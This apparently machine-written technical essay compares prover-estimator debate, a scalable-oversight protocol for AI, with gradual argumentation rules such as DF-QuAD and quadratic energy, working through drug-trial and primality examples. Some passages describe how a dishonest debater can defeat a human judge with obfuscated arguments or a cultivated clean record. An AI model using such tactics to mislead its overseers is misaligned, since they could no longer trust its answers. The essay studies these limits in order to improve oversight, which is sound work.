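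A flaw that breaks just over half the evidence can make the majority fail more often than the post's blind spot, which breaks every piece and which the post wrongly calls the worst case. With 21 votes, a flaw that breaks a random 11 of them can occur 19% of the time while each vote is still wrong only 10% of the time. The majority then fails almost twice as often as in the post's example. This mistake doesn't weaken the criticism, because the evidence can be worse than in that example.

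As a partial defence, the post suggests estimating the correlation from many past debates with the same prover, and distrusting a vote when the bound is too high. This would take a lot of data. If two pieces each have a 10% error rate, both are wrong 1% of the time when they are independent, and 1.09% of the time when their correlation is 0.01. Telling these rates apart with reasonable confidence takes around 50,000 pairs of pieces whose correctness somebody has established separately. The post adds that a patient adversary could build up a clean record first. It also considers letting the debaters argue about whether the evidence is independent, but they would need evidence for that too, and the same question would arise about that evidence.

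### What the correction did to the theorem

The 2026 revision no longer contains the voting theorem. The corrected definition of stability, which limits only marginal probabilities, already allows for every possible correlation between Bob's errors. Independent evidence therefore earns Alice no credit, and adding votes makes her argument slightly more sensitive. The linear program for fractional block sensitivity gives these values for an AND of ten claims, all of them true:

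| Pieces of evidence for each claim | Chance that the AND fails if each piece is independently wrong 10% of the time | ρ under the corrected definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 10 |
| 3 | 25% | 15 |
| 5 | 8% | 16.7 |
| 7 | 2.7% | 17.5 |

Suppose each of ten claims is decided by the majority of three pieces of evidence. If each piece is wrong with probability ε, the majority can be wrong with probability 1.5ε, as with the three drug trials. If Bob arranges for the ten majorities to fail at different times, the AND of the ten claims fails with probability 15ε.

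With three levels, the original argument has 1,000 statements at the bottom. The version with three votes has a ρ^d of 3,375, so debating it takes more work than checking every statement in the original. Repeating the evidence for each step of a proof doesn't make the proof stable under the corrected definition. The claim itself must still hold when some of its parts fail, as a claim about most of the literature does.

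The post's criticism still applies after the revision, but in a different form. Prover-estimator debate can now handle a flaw that makes Bob wrong about several trials at once. But if three trials all used the same faulty test, most trials may have found the drug effective even though it isn't. Whoever chooses the aggregator has to decide whether agreement among most trials supports the claim that the drug is effective. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* requires that people can easily verify that correct answers to the subclaims give the correct answer to the claim. A careful judge would reject a plain majority vote over trials that share a test, even if that meant losing a true conclusion.

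### Barnes's objection

Barnes objected that the stability condition excluded proofs, which was true of the 2025 definition. The corrected definition admits an AND of q subclaims with ρ = q, but the debate then takes no less work than searching the whole tree, and no protocol that relies on human verdicts alone can do much better. The objection therefore still holds in practice for long proofs.

This objection is weaker for arguments with only a few steps of this kind. Both protocols use a single ρ for the whole tree, so a three-way AND at one of ten levels would raise ρ from 1.5 to 3 everywhere, and ρ^d from 58 to 59,049. But the soundness proof in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* multiplies one factor for each level, so it still holds if ρ differs between levels. Nine levels of majority votes and one AND then give 1.5⁹ × 3, or about 115. If the debaters agree in advance which level has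 the AND, it only doubles the number of debates needed.

Barnes also maintained that the new protocol left the examples from 2020 unsolved, but thought the problem might still be manageable. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, and Barnes thought it quite plausible that the 2020 recipe for defending any false claim would fail under fairly weak assumptions about what the debaters know. The honest debaters in the physics experiments may also have used poor tactics, and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But Barnes found it easy to think of exceptions, such as Paul Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate without translated texts. Such a model may be able to identify a correct translation without having a short, stable argument for it.

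Barnes also hoped for a protocol that accepts a long, fragile argument if the debaters would know where to look for a flaw. The mathematics behind the Miller–Rabin test is one such argument. It fails if any lemma is false, but people who understand the concepts can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is right. When Alice claims that a long number has no factor in any of three intervals, nobody has a comparable way to tell which interval to doubt.

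An aggregator doesn't capture this difference, because both arguments are ANDs. The 2024 sketch in which Bob plants questions with known answers was an attempt to measure the difference by testing whether Alice would notice a flaw if there were one. Without that measurement, the honest and obfuscated arguments have to meet the same limit on ρ. Even a protocol that solved this problem would leave out anything a model knows but can't put into an argument that people understand, as Barnes pointed out.

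### Proofs and evidence

Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that if each human judgement is a little imprecise, an argument that depends on all of them being exactly right deserves suspicion. In the honest argument trees from the physics debates, for example, small doubts about thirty necessary steps added up to a large doubt about the conclusion, even for a judge who checked every step. A better debate protocol wouldn't make such an argument more reliable.

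This defence doesn't apply to mathematics, where each step can be exact. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest dividing the work, which they call an optimistic hope. Debaters would have to prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Prover-estimator debate would handle claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in empirical science or legal arguments.

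The division would also make mixed arguments more stable, since Bob can't plausibly doubt a subclaim that a computer has verified. If Lean verifies nine of the ten subclaims in an AND, only one can still be wrong, so ρ falls from 10 to 1.

The two parts could work together on a claim that a number is prime. Instead of three intervals, Alice can offer 99 runs of the Miller–Rabin test, each using a number drawn by the trusted random source. A prime passes every run, while a composite number passes each run with a probability of at most one in four and so will almost certainly fail most of them. If Alice claims only that most of the runs succeed, her argument has a ρ of just under 2. Lean can check the theorem that gives the one-in-four limit. The random source makes the runs independent, which is seldom possible with records or published trials.

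Many arguments fit neither side of this division. A software design review or an experimental plan may depend on a chain of judgements that nobody can write in Lean, and there may be little separate evidence for each judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask for a precise account of which problems have stable arguments.

### Alice has to know the answers

Stability would be easy to achieve if Alice could use any subclaims she liked. When Thomas Kwa, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, asked which claims might lack a stable argument, Irving replied that an argument must also be compact and A-provable. A-provable means that Alice knows the correct answer to every subclaim that can come up.

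Irving uses an example from algebra to show what would happen without that condition. One can extend a table of yes-or-no answers to a polynomial that also has values at many points outside the table. The value at any one point then follows from the values at other points in many different ways. Each way gives a separate check on the original answer, so there is always plenty of independent evidence. But the extra points don't correspond to ordinary questions, and computing the polynomial there may be far harder than answering Alice's original question, so she could have a stable argument that she couldn't defend.

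Splitting a claim into more familiar subclaims may therefore leave her with an AND, while a more robust set of subclaims may include some she can't answer. Nobody has measured how often a model can find an argument that avoids both problems.

Jacob Pfau proposed a test for this in the same discussion. Two debaters see a textbook's proof of theorem X, and a judge who doesn't see it has to decide whether the proof uses theorem Y. Checking that a proof is correct doesn't answer this, because a dishonest debater can produce a different correct proof that uses unusual techniques. The debaters have to argue about which proof is more natural, much as a researcher might argue about which experiment to run next. Pfau didn't know what independent evidence would look like for such a question.

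## How gradual argumentation passes strength upward

Gradual argumentation uses the whole tree, whereas a debate follows only one path down it. A fixed formula combines the base scores from the bottom of the tree to the top, and no opponent disputes the scores along the way.

A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework consists of a finite set of arguments, an attack relation and a support relation between them, and a function τ that gives every argument a base score between 0 and 1. The strength of an argument, written σ, also lies between 0 and 1. An argument's children are its direct attackers and supporters.

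Potyka's tutorial suggests setting base scores from a source's track record. An expert who has been right five times and wrong twice gets a score of 0.67 after one imaginary success and one imaginary failure are added to the record, but only 0.56 after ten of each. In *Automatic evaluation of design alternatives with quantitative argumentation* (2015), Baroni, Romano and colleagues let engineers supply the scores and found choosing them "far from simple". In newer systems, a language model often supplies them. *ARGORA* (2026) averages a model's ratings for relevance, evidence and logic. In *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), the agent that writes an argument also scores it. Any of these scores could easily have been somewhat different, so it matters how much a small change in them can alter the result.

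### Two steps

Nearly all the rules in use are modular, meaning they work in two steps. An aggregation function combines the children's strengths into one number, which is positive if the support is stronger and negative if the attack is stronger. An influence function then uses that number to move the parent's base score up towards 1 or down towards 0. In a tree, the arguments at the bottom have no children and keep their base scores, so the calculation starts there and works upwards.

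*Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (2025) points out that an argument's strength depends only on its own base score and the aggregated strengths of its attackers and supporters. Three supporters, each with a strength of 0.9, therefore have the same effect whether they come from three laboratories or from one.

DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate, comes from Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016), in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates*. It combines the supporters' strengths s into v⁺ and the attackers' strengths into v⁻, using the same formula for both:

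v = 1 − Π(1 − s), or 0 if there are none.

The strength is then

σ = τ + (1 − τ)(v⁺ − v⁻) if v⁺ ≥ v⁻, and σ = τ − τ(v⁻ − v⁺) otherwise.

Potyka's quadratic energy rule adds the strengths instead. The energy E is the sum of the supporters' strengths minus the sum of the attackers' strengths, and

σ = τ + (1 − τ)h(E) − τh(−E), where h(x) = x²/(1 + x²) for positive x and 0 otherwise.

The Euler-based rule of Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2018) uses the same E with a different influence function:

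σ = 1 − (1 − τ²)/(1 + τe^E).

Take an argument with a base score of 0.5 and three supporters of strength 0.9. In DF-QuAD, v⁺ is 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999, so the strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.999 = 0.9995. For the other two rules, E is 2.7. Quadratic energy gives h(2.7) = 7.29/8.29 = 0.88 and a strength of 0.94. The Euler-based rule gives 1 − 0.75/8.44 = 0.91. The rules disagree much more about some other sets of children:

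| Children of an argument with base score 0.5 | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy | Euler-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supporter of 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Three supporters of 0.9 | 0.9995 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Three attackers of 0.9 | 0.0005 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Three supporters of 0.9 and ten attackers of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.29 |

DF-QuAD and quadratic energy treat attack and support symmetrically, but the Euler-based rule does not. Under that rule, three supporters raise the score by 0.41, while three equally strong attackers lower it by only 0.23. No number of attackers can push the score below τ², which is 0.25 here.

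A fourth rule, based on a type of neural network called a multilayer perceptron, multiplies the odds τ/(1 − τ) by e^E. It gives the argument with three supporters a strength of 0.94.

In Rago and colleagues' version of a two-level engineering example, the question is how to control the ventilation in a room, and one answer is a building management system. Two arguments support this answer: the system saves energy, and elderly occupants need simple settings. Three arguments attack the one about elderly occupants, for instance that the building is meant for young professionals. Every base score is 0.5. Under DF-QuAD, the three attacks reduce the argument about elderly occupants to 0.06, and the answer ends at 0.77. Quadratic energy reduces that argument to 0.15 and the Euler-based rule reduces it to 0.33, but by coincidence both put the answer at 0.65.

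### The jump in QuAD

DF-QuAD replaced an older rule called QuAD, which Baroni and colleagues designed for decisions like this one. QuAD calculates one score from the attackers, τΠ(1 − s), and another from the supporters, 1 − (1 − τ)Π(1 − s). An argument with only attackers or only supporters gets the corresponding score, and an argument with both gets the average of the two.

When an argument with supporters gets its first attacker, QuAD can lower its strength too much, even if the attacker is weak. In Rago and colleagues' version of the ventilation example, the other answer, letting the occupants control the system, starts with a strength of 0.950. After someone objects that careless users can waste energy, QuAD lowers it to 0.675. These figures correspond to a base score of 0.5, a supporter of 0.9 and an attacker of only 0.2. Under DF-QuAD, the same objection lowers the answer's strength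 to 0.850.

Weakening the objection hardly helps. As its strength approaches 0, QuAD's result approaches 0.725, and it returns to 0.950 only when the strength is exactly 0. The rival answer has a strength of 0.925, so in QuAD any objection with a strength above 0 reverses the ranking. In DF-QuAD, the objection needs a strength above 0.05 to reverse it.

The same thing happens in the other direction. Under QuAD, an attacker of strength 1 reduces an argument with a base score of 0.5 to 0, but adding a supporter with almost no strength raises it to 0.25. Rago and colleagues considered the drop out of proportion in engineering design but thought it might be acceptable in online democratic debates.

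### Saturation

DF-QuAD has no jumps, but a single very strong child can make the others irrelevant. Rago, Čyras and Toni, in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, prove that adding an attacker of strength 1 brings v⁻ to 1, whatever the other attackers are. The same is true of supporters and v⁺. If an argument has an attacker and a supporter that both have strength 1, it keeps its base score however many other arguments attack it.

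Alfano and colleagues give an example in which every base score is 1. Under DF-QuAD, a single attacker reduces the main argument's strength to 0. Adding a second attacker and one supporter returns it to 1, although the two additions are equally strong and attackers still outnumber supporters.

Children don't need a strength of exactly 1 to have nearly this effect. In the last row of the table above, DF-QuAD gives ten attackers of strength 0.5 a combined strength of 0.999. Three supporters of strength 0.9 also combine to 0.999, so the two sides tie. The other two rules add the strengths instead, which gives 5 for attack and 2.7 for support.

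*From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026) compares how much a single child can change an argument's strength. In DF-QuAD, a child of strength 1 moves the argument's strength to 0 or 1, regardless of its base score. In quadratic energy, the same child moves it only halfway there. The Euler-based rule has the opposite problem, since an argument with a base score of 0 or 1 never moves, whatever its children. ARGORA avoids base scores of exactly 0 and 1 because extreme scores can make the structure of the argument irrelevant.

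Saturation also explains a difference that *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) reports. Both DF-QuAD and quadratic energy are monotone, so extra support never lowers a strength, but only quadratic energy is strictly monotone, so that extra support always raises it. (Alfano and colleagues mark DF-QuAD as failing monotonicity, but the condition they state in words allows ties, and DF-QuAD satisfies it.)

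Adding up the strengths avoids saturation, but then the size of the disagreement no longer matters. Suppose an argument has a base score of 1 and two attackers of strength 1. Quadratic energy gives it 0.2. With 1,002 attackers and 1,000 supporters, it still gives 0.2, although the two sides are now almost equal. Alfano and colleagues therefore divide by the total amount of argument. If S is the summed strength of the supporters and A that of the attackers, they replace E = S − A with

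δ = E|E|/(S + A).

A second version divides by the larger of S and A. With seven attackers and five supporters, δ is −1/3 instead of −2, and the argument keeps a strength of 0.9. With 1,002 attackers and 1,000 supporters, it keeps almost all of its strength.

The new rules use δ either in quadratic energy's influence function or in a simpler one that moves the strength in proportion to δ until it reaches 0 or 1. In the experiments, E stayed near −2 as up to 1,000 supporters and matching attackers were added. As the two sides became nearly even, three of the older rules still moved the main argument's strength just as far, while DF-QuAD and all the new rules moved it less and less.

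The new aggregate is more sensitive to a first weak attacker when an argument has only supporters. The attacker lowers δ by about three times its own strength, because it reduces E and also increases the total. The paper's claim that a larger E always means a larger δ is also false. An argument with 102 units of support and 100 of attack has an E of 2 and a δ of 0.02, while one with a single supporter of strength 1 has an E and a δ of 1.

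### How steep each rule is

A rule's slope measures how much an argument's strength changes per unit of change in a child's strength. In DF-QuAD, if an argument has only attackers, the slope for one of them is the argument's base score τ times the product of (1 − s) over the other attackers, where s is each one's strength. The slope is steepest when the other attackers are weak.

If an argument has a base score of 1 and ten attackers of strength 0, raising each attacker to 0.01 lowers the argument's strength from 1 to 0.904, nearly ten times the change in any one attacker. In general, when q attackers near 0 all change by the same small amount, the strength of such an argument changes by up to q times that amount. But if the ten attackers already have a strength of 0.5, they have reduced the argument's strength almost to 0, so a small change in one attacker changes it by only 0.002 times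 as much.

Quadratic energy differs near 0, where the slope of h, 2x/(1 + x²)², is zero. The slope peaks at about 0.65 when x is 0.58, then falls. Ten attackers with a strength of 0.01 each reduce an argument with a base score of 1 only to 0.990. Raising each attacker's strength from 0.05 to 0.06, near the steepest point, lowers the argument's strength from 0.80 to 0.735, which is 6.5 times the change in each attacker.

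Because of the flat region, quadratic energy barely changes a claim's score when support only slightly outweighs attack. In *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*, Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) score the claim that a carbon tax reduces emissions. The claim has a base score of 0.7, a supporter with strength 0.8 and an attacker with strength 0.6. The difference of 0.2 between supporter and attacker raises the claim's score only to 0.712. It would rise to 0.76 under DF-QuAD and to 0.725 under the Euler-based rule.

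The slope of the Euler-based rule is at most (1 − τ²)/4 per unit of E, so it never reaches a quarter. For q children that all change by the same small amount, the limits are:

| Rule | Largest change in the strength, per unit of change in every child | Where the rule is steepest |
|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | q times the larger of τ and 1 − τ | All children near 0 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.65q times the larger of τ and 1 − τ | Support and attack differ by 0.58 |
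| Euler-based | q(1 − τ²)/4 | E equals ln(1/τ) |

DF-QuAD's slope also changes abruptly where attack and support are equal, unless the base score is 0.5. With a base score of 0.9, an excess of attack lowers the strength by 0.9 times the excess, while an excess of support raises it by only 0.1 times the excess. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025) puts a weight on each attack and support and states that in graphs without cycles, DF-QuAD strengths have a derivative with respect to these weights. This is true except where the slope changes abruptly.

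### Slopes over many levels

In a tree, the slopes multiply from level to level. One example is a tree with ten levels above the bottom, where every argument in those levels has a base score of 0 and three supporters. The 59,049 arguments at the bottom all have the same strength s.

Under DF-QuAD, the strength at the top is 1 − (1 − s)^59,049. Raising s, the strength at the bottom, from 0 to 0.0001 therefore raises the strength at the top from 0 to 0.997, because each tiny strength counts as a little more support.

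Quadratic energy has a threshold instead. Each level replaces s with 9s²/(1 + 9s²), which leaves s unchanged at about 0.127. Below that value, the strength shrinks towards 0 from level to level, so tiny strengths have practically no effect at the top. Above it, the strength grows towards 0.87. If the bottom arguments have a strength of 0.12, the top ends at practically 0, but if they have 0.13, it ends at 0.78.

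The Euler-based rule can't raise the strength of an argument with a base score of 0, so suppose that all the arguments above the bottom have a base score of 0.5. At each level, a change in the children's strengths shrinks to at most 3 × 0.75/4, or 56%, of its size. Over ten levels, changing every bottom argument from 0 to 1 moves the top by at most about 0.003, so neither errors nor correct information at the bottom has much effect on the top.

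The number of children multiplied by the slope for each child determines whether a small change grows or shrinks at each level. With many more children per argument, even the Euler-based rule can amplify small changes.

### What Lipschitz constants guarantee

A function has a Lipschitz constant λ if its outputs never differ by more than λ times the difference between their inputs. *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation* (Potyka, 2018) derives these constants separately for aggregation and influence functions. If an argument has q children, the aggregation functions of all three rules have a constant of q. The influence function has a constant of 1/4 in the Euler-based rule and the larger of τ and 1 − τ in DF-QuAD. For quadratic energy, the paper gives twice the larger of τ and 1 − τ, which is valid but about three times the smallest valid constant.

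Potyka used the constants to prove convergence in graphs with cycles. If two arguments attack each other, neither strength can be computed first, so a program has to start from the base scores and update all the strengths repeatedly. If the product of the two constants is below 1 for every argument, each update brings any two sets of strengths closer together. The strengths therefore converge to a single solution, and they come within ε of it after about log ε/log λ updates, where λ is now the largest product. Trees don't need this guarantee, but the same constants limit how much an error can grow from one level to the next.

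The condition is restrictive. With base scores strictly between 0 and 1, it covers DF-QuAD only if no argument has more than one child, and it covers the Euler-based rule with up to four children per argument. Potyka's constant for quadratic energy is too large for the condition to cover any graph with arrows. If the constant is replaced with the true maximum of 0.65, the same proof covers three children per argument when all base scores are 0.5.

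Beyond these limits, the updates can fail to converge. In Potyka's example, two arguments have base scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and each attacks itself and supports the other. Under DF-QuAD, the two strengths soon swap places at every update, one close to 1 and the other close to 0. The updates overshoot a solution at 0.64 and 0.36. They reach it if the steps are smaller, for example if each update moves the strengths only half as far.

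Another fix is to weaken the influence function, but this limits how far strengths can move. Potyka proves that a strength can never move further from its base score than the influence function's constant times the largest possible aggregate. He calls a rule open-minded if enough attackers or supporters can bring a strength arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. The Euler-based rule isn't open-minded. If an argument and its attackers all have a base score of 0.9, one attacker reduces the argument's strength to 0.86, and ten or a hundred reduce it to 0.81. Under quadratic energy, one attacker reduces it to 0.50 and ten reduce it to 0.01.

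Even when the updates settle, there may be more than one solution. Rago, Čyras and Toni conjectured that DF-QuAD has only one solution when all base scores are 0.5, but a graph of twenty arguments is a counterexample. The arguments form two groups of ten, and each argument attacks all ten in the other group. In one solution, each argument in the first group has a strength of about 0.497 and each in the second about 0.0005. Swapping the groups gives a second solution, and in a third every argument has a strength of about 0.128.

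*On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (Rapberger, Russo and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to arguments that attack only in combination. In the paper's example, the case against a picnic needs both a forecast of bad weather and the absence of friends. If these have scores of 0.1 and 0.2, the picnic should remain much more acceptable than if both have a score of 1. An ordinary framework treats each child separately, so it can't represent this joint attack directly. The new rules first combine the scores within each group, which adds a third Lipschitz constant to the product. In tests on artificial examples, the new rules converged in 90% of cases, compared with about 70% for a method that translates the problem into an ordinary framework.

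Alfano and colleagues proved a similar result for a smooth version of their proportional rule. A parameter γ sets how strongly the children count. If no argument has more than d children, the rule is certain to converge when γ is below 2/(3d). For the version that divides by the larger side, the limit is 1/d. With γ set to 1, far above these limits, their rules still converged on at least 95% of 3,000 test graphs.

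### Another meaning of stability

Stability limits how much errors grow in debate, but in gradual argumentation the stability principle requires an argument without attackers or supporters to keep its base score. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) describes it as a special case of balance, which requires an argument to keep its base score whenever its attackers and supporters are equally strong.

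Potyka defines modular rules with two conditions that together ensure the principle holds. The aggregate must be 0 when there are no children, and an aggregate of 0 must leave the base score unchanged. All the rules described so far satisfy the principle, including QuAD, despite its jump. So does DF-QuAD, although it can turn 0.0001 at the bottom of a tree into 0.997 at the top.

Some recent rules have kept the principle while changing the scale. *Latent Debate* (2025) uses scores from −1 to 1, where a negative score counts against the decision in question. Two arguments with the same sign support each other, and two with opposite signs attack. The rule is

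σ = tanh(E) + τ(1 − tanh|E|),

where E is the sum of the children's strengths and tanh is a function that levels off at −1 and 1. If E is 0, the strength is τ. In its example, "We should go play football" starts at 0.5, and a warning of rain starts at −0.5. A dry forecast of 0.1 weakens the warning to −0.35. Together with a supporter of 0.6, this leaves football at 0.62.

The system in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* doesn't satisfy the principle. It passes every score through a logistic function, even when an argument has no children, so a base score of 0 becomes 0.50 and a base score of 1 becomes 0.73. An argument that a reviewer adds with a base score of 0.85 ends at 0.70 if nobody attacks or supports it.

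### Finding which inputs matter

Several recent works trace a result back to its inputs. Rago and colleagues had already worked backward through DF-QuAD to find that an objection to user control needed a base score of 0.05 to make the two ventilation answers equally strong. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* traces results back to the weights on the arrows. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) also multiplies each child's strength by the weight of its arrow before aggregating.

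*Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) considers why one argument ends up stronger than another, and measures how the gap changes when part of the graph is removed. Removing one argument at a time can be misleading under a rule that saturates, such as DF-QuAD. If a claim has two supporters of strength 1, either alone is enough to give it a strength of 1. Each supporter then appears to contribute nothing when removed, although together they may have raised the claim from 0. *Set Contribution Functions* measures the contribution of whole sets of arguments, which can reveal their joint effect.

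A slope has a similar limitation because it describes only small changes around the current scores. With ten levels of quadratic energy and a strength of 0 at the bottom, the slope at the top is exactly zero, yet raising all the bottom scores to 0.13 brings the top to 0.78. To find out how much input error is tolerable, one has to account for every combination of scores within the allowed range. For a tree, checking two combinations is enough, because more support never lowers a strength and more attack never raises it under any of the three rules. The highest possible result comes from setting every score that helps the top claim to its upper limit and every score that hurts it to its lower limit. Reversing those choices gives the lowest.

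## The same argument scored both ways

Suppose three trials of a drug each have a 90% chance of being positive. A gradual rule scores a claim about the trials from those three numbers alone, but the claim's probability also depends on whether the negative results tend to coincide.

The claim that all three trials are positive is least likely to be true if no two are ever negative together. Each trial is then negative in a different 10% of cases, so the claim holds in only 70% of cases. It holds in 72.9% if the trials are independent, and in 90% if they are always negative together. A majority vote is least likely to be positive if the trials turn negative two at a time, which can happen in 15% of cases. The claim that at least one trial is positive is least likely to be true if all three turn negative together.

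| Claim about the three trials | Worst correlation | Independent | Best correlation | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All are positive (AND) | 0.70 | 0.729 | 0.90 | 0.729 | 0.92 |
| Most are positive (majority) | 0.85 | 0.972 | 1 | 0.993 or 0.970 | 0.89 or 0.67 |
| At least one is positive (OR) | 0.90 | 0.999 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.88 |

Each worst-case figure is 1 minus 0.1 times ρ. When all the trials are really positive, ρ is 3 for AND, 1.5 for the majority and 1 for OR, which gives 0.7, 0.85 and 0.9. The scores under the two gradual rules depend on how one draws the claims as graphs.

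### Drawing the claims

For OR, the claim gets a base score of 0 and three supporters of strength 0.9. DF-QuAD gives it 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999.

AND is harder to draw, because each supporter in an ordinary graph helps the claim separately. Prakken points out in *Philosophical reflections on Argument Strength and Gradual Acceptability* that standard bipolar frameworks can't express support from a set of statements. For instance, "SUVs are safe" and "safety matters to us" together favour buying an SUV, but neither gives much support alone. One workaround is to draw the ways the claim could fail as attackers. The claim gets a base score of 1, and three arguments of strength 0.1 attack it, each representing a negative result in one of the trials. DF-QuAD then gives 0.9³ = 0.729.

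So DF-QuAD gives both claims the same values as the probabilities calculated by assuming independence. *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (2022), which builds a forecasting method on DF-QuAD, writes the rule for combining two strengths as v₁ + v₂ − v₁v₂, which is also the probability that at least one of two independent events happens. In a tree of ANDs and ORs drawn in this way, DF-QuAD gives the exact probability at every level, as long as the statements at the bottom are independent and none appears twice.

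Quadratic energy gives 0.92 for AND ("all are positive") and 0.88 for OR ("at least one is positive"). These can't be the probabilities of those claims. Three trials can't all be positive more often than any one of them is, so AND can't exceed 0.9. At least one must be positive at least that often, so OR can't be below 0.9. Quadratic energy also scores AND above OR, although OR is true whenever AND is. The Euler-based rule never changes a base score of 0 or 1, so it gives 0 for OR and 1 for AND regardless of the trial results.

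None of these rules can express a majority vote in a single step. Under DF-QuAD, each extra supporter adds less than the one before, but in a majority vote among three trials, only the second positive result changes the outcome. Weights on the arrows, as in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, shrink the contributions without changing this pattern.

The graph therefore needs a layer in between. Most of the trials are positive if trials 1 and 2 are both positive, or 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. Each pair is an AND with a strength of 0.81, and an OR of the three pairs gives 1 − 0.19³ = 0.993. This is too high even for independent trials, because every trial belongs to two pairs. If trial 1 is negative, two of the pairs fail together, but DF-QuAD treats their failures as independent. It puts the risk of a wrong vote at 0.7%, but the actual risk for independent trials is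 2.8%.

"Most of the trials are positive" can also be stated as "no two trials are both negative." This version has three attackers of strength 0.01 each, and DF-QuAD returns 0.99³ = 0.970. The two descriptions are logically equivalent but get different scores. Quadratic energy gives a much wider gap, with scores of 0.89 and 0.67.

### When the parts share a cause

Suppose all three trials used the same test, and there is a 10% chance that the test is faulty and every result worthless. All three claims then have a probability of 90%. Bob can express this exactly in a joint distribution that puts 90% on three positive trials and 10% on three negative ones.

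In an argument graph, we can add an argument about the faulty test, with a strength of 0.1, that counts against each trial. DF-QuAD then reduces each trial to 0.9 and gives the same 0.729, 0.993 and 0.999 as before. The graph contains the common cause, but the formula for each claim uses only the strengths of its children, and those are the same as if three unrelated problems had each reduced one trial to 0.9.

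Correlation between errors matters more as the tree gets deeper. If each trial is wrong 10% of the time independently, a majority vote of three trials is wrong 2.8% of the time, a majority vote of three such votes is wrong 0.23% of the time, and a third level of voting reduces the error to about 1 in 60,000. With the worst correlation, the error rises from 10% to 15%, 22.5% and 34% over the same three levels.

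Obfuscated arguments are the extreme case, because their errors are as far from independent as they can be. When Alice claims that the long composite number is prime, Bob gives each of her three intervals a two-thirds chance of containing no factor, but his joint distribution makes her claim certainly false. If the intervals are instead joined by an AND in an argument graph, with the same two-thirds for each, her false claim gets stronger the more finely she divides the argument. DF-QuAD gives it a strength of 0.30 with three intervals and 0.35 if she splits each interval into three, so that each part has an eight-ninths chance of containing no factor. Further splitting brings it close to 0.37. Quadratic energy gives 0.50 with three intervals, 0.92 with nine parts, and practically 1 after the third split.

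If somebody has run the Miller–Rabin test, gradual argumentation can address the problem by adding the result to the graph as an attacker of strength 1 on the top claim. DF-QuAD then gives the claim a strength of 0, while quadratic energy gives it 0.20 with three intervals and 0.50 after many splits. Bob doesn't need an extra argument, because his joint distribution has to agree with what he has already said about the claim.

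### A claim and its parts

Bob gives a probability for a claim before he gives probabilities for its parts. Suppose he gives a probability of 0.9 that all three trials are positive. If he then treats the trials as independent and gives each a probability of 0.9, his new distribution implies a probability of only 0.729 for the claim. If Alice called his estimate too high, she earns 0.171 times the weight of the round on average. Bob can avoid this loss by making the negative results coincide. With 0.9 for each trial, he can defend any probability between 0.7 and 0.9 for the claim. If he had said 0.6, he would have to lower the probability of at least one trial to stay consistent, and Alice could then send that trial to the human judge.

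A gradual rule combines a claim's base score with the scores of its parts without checking whether they match. If the claim that all three trials are positive has a base score of 0.9 instead of 1, DF-QuAD multiplies 0.9 by 0.729 and gets 0.656. This is lower than any correlation between the trials allows, because the base score acts like a fourth independent condition. Similarly, a base score above 0 in an OR acts like an extra supporter.

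That makes sense if the base score stands for something the children leave out, such as a general doubt about the company that ran the trials. But if a language model gives the claim 0.9 partly because of the trials, the rule counts the trials twice. Bob's estimate can include everything he knows, because the debate rules compare it with his later answers and never combine the two.

The two methods also differ in how much of the tree they need. With ten levels and three subclaims per claim, a gradual rule needs 59,049 base scores at the bottom and another 29,524 above them. In a debate on the same tree, Alice writes out only thirty subclaims, and Bob gives 81 numbers, made up of one opening estimate and ten joint distributions of eight probabilities each.

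A gradual rule takes more work, but it scores every argument in the tree without randomness. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026), which uses DF-QuAD in a system for language models, notes that the rule is deterministic once the graph and base scores are fixed. A single debate produces a payoff that depends on random draws, and the only probability it gives for the top claim is the one Bob stated at the start. The payoffs matter because they teach Bob to state better probabilities.

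### What gets checked, and who can object

Suppose the third trial was negative, although it has a score of 0.9 like the others. A gradual rule still gives a strength of 0.729 to the claim that all three trials are positive. In a debate, Alice can pick the third trial and say that Bob's 0.9 is too high. The human finds that the trial was negative, and Alice gains 0.9.

Systematic errors in the scores do more damage. If a model gives 0.9 to three independent statements that are each true only 70% of the time, the real probabilities are 0.343 for AND, 0.784 for the majority and 0.973 for OR. The error is largest for AND, whose score is more than twice as high as it should be. Someone could check a sample of the base scores against the facts, but the framework doesn't require it. A debate checks only one statement at the bottom of the tree, but Bob has a reason to be careful with all of them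 because he doesn't know which one Alice will choose.

Argument graphs are better at handling objections. Suppose a critic says that the patients in the third trial could tell whether they were getting the drug. If this objection has a strength of 0.5, DF-QuAD lowers the third trial's score from 0.9 to 0.45, and the score of the claim that all three are positive from 0.729 to 0.364. A reader can see what caused the drop and can attack the objection, perhaps by citing a survey in which the patients guessed wrong.

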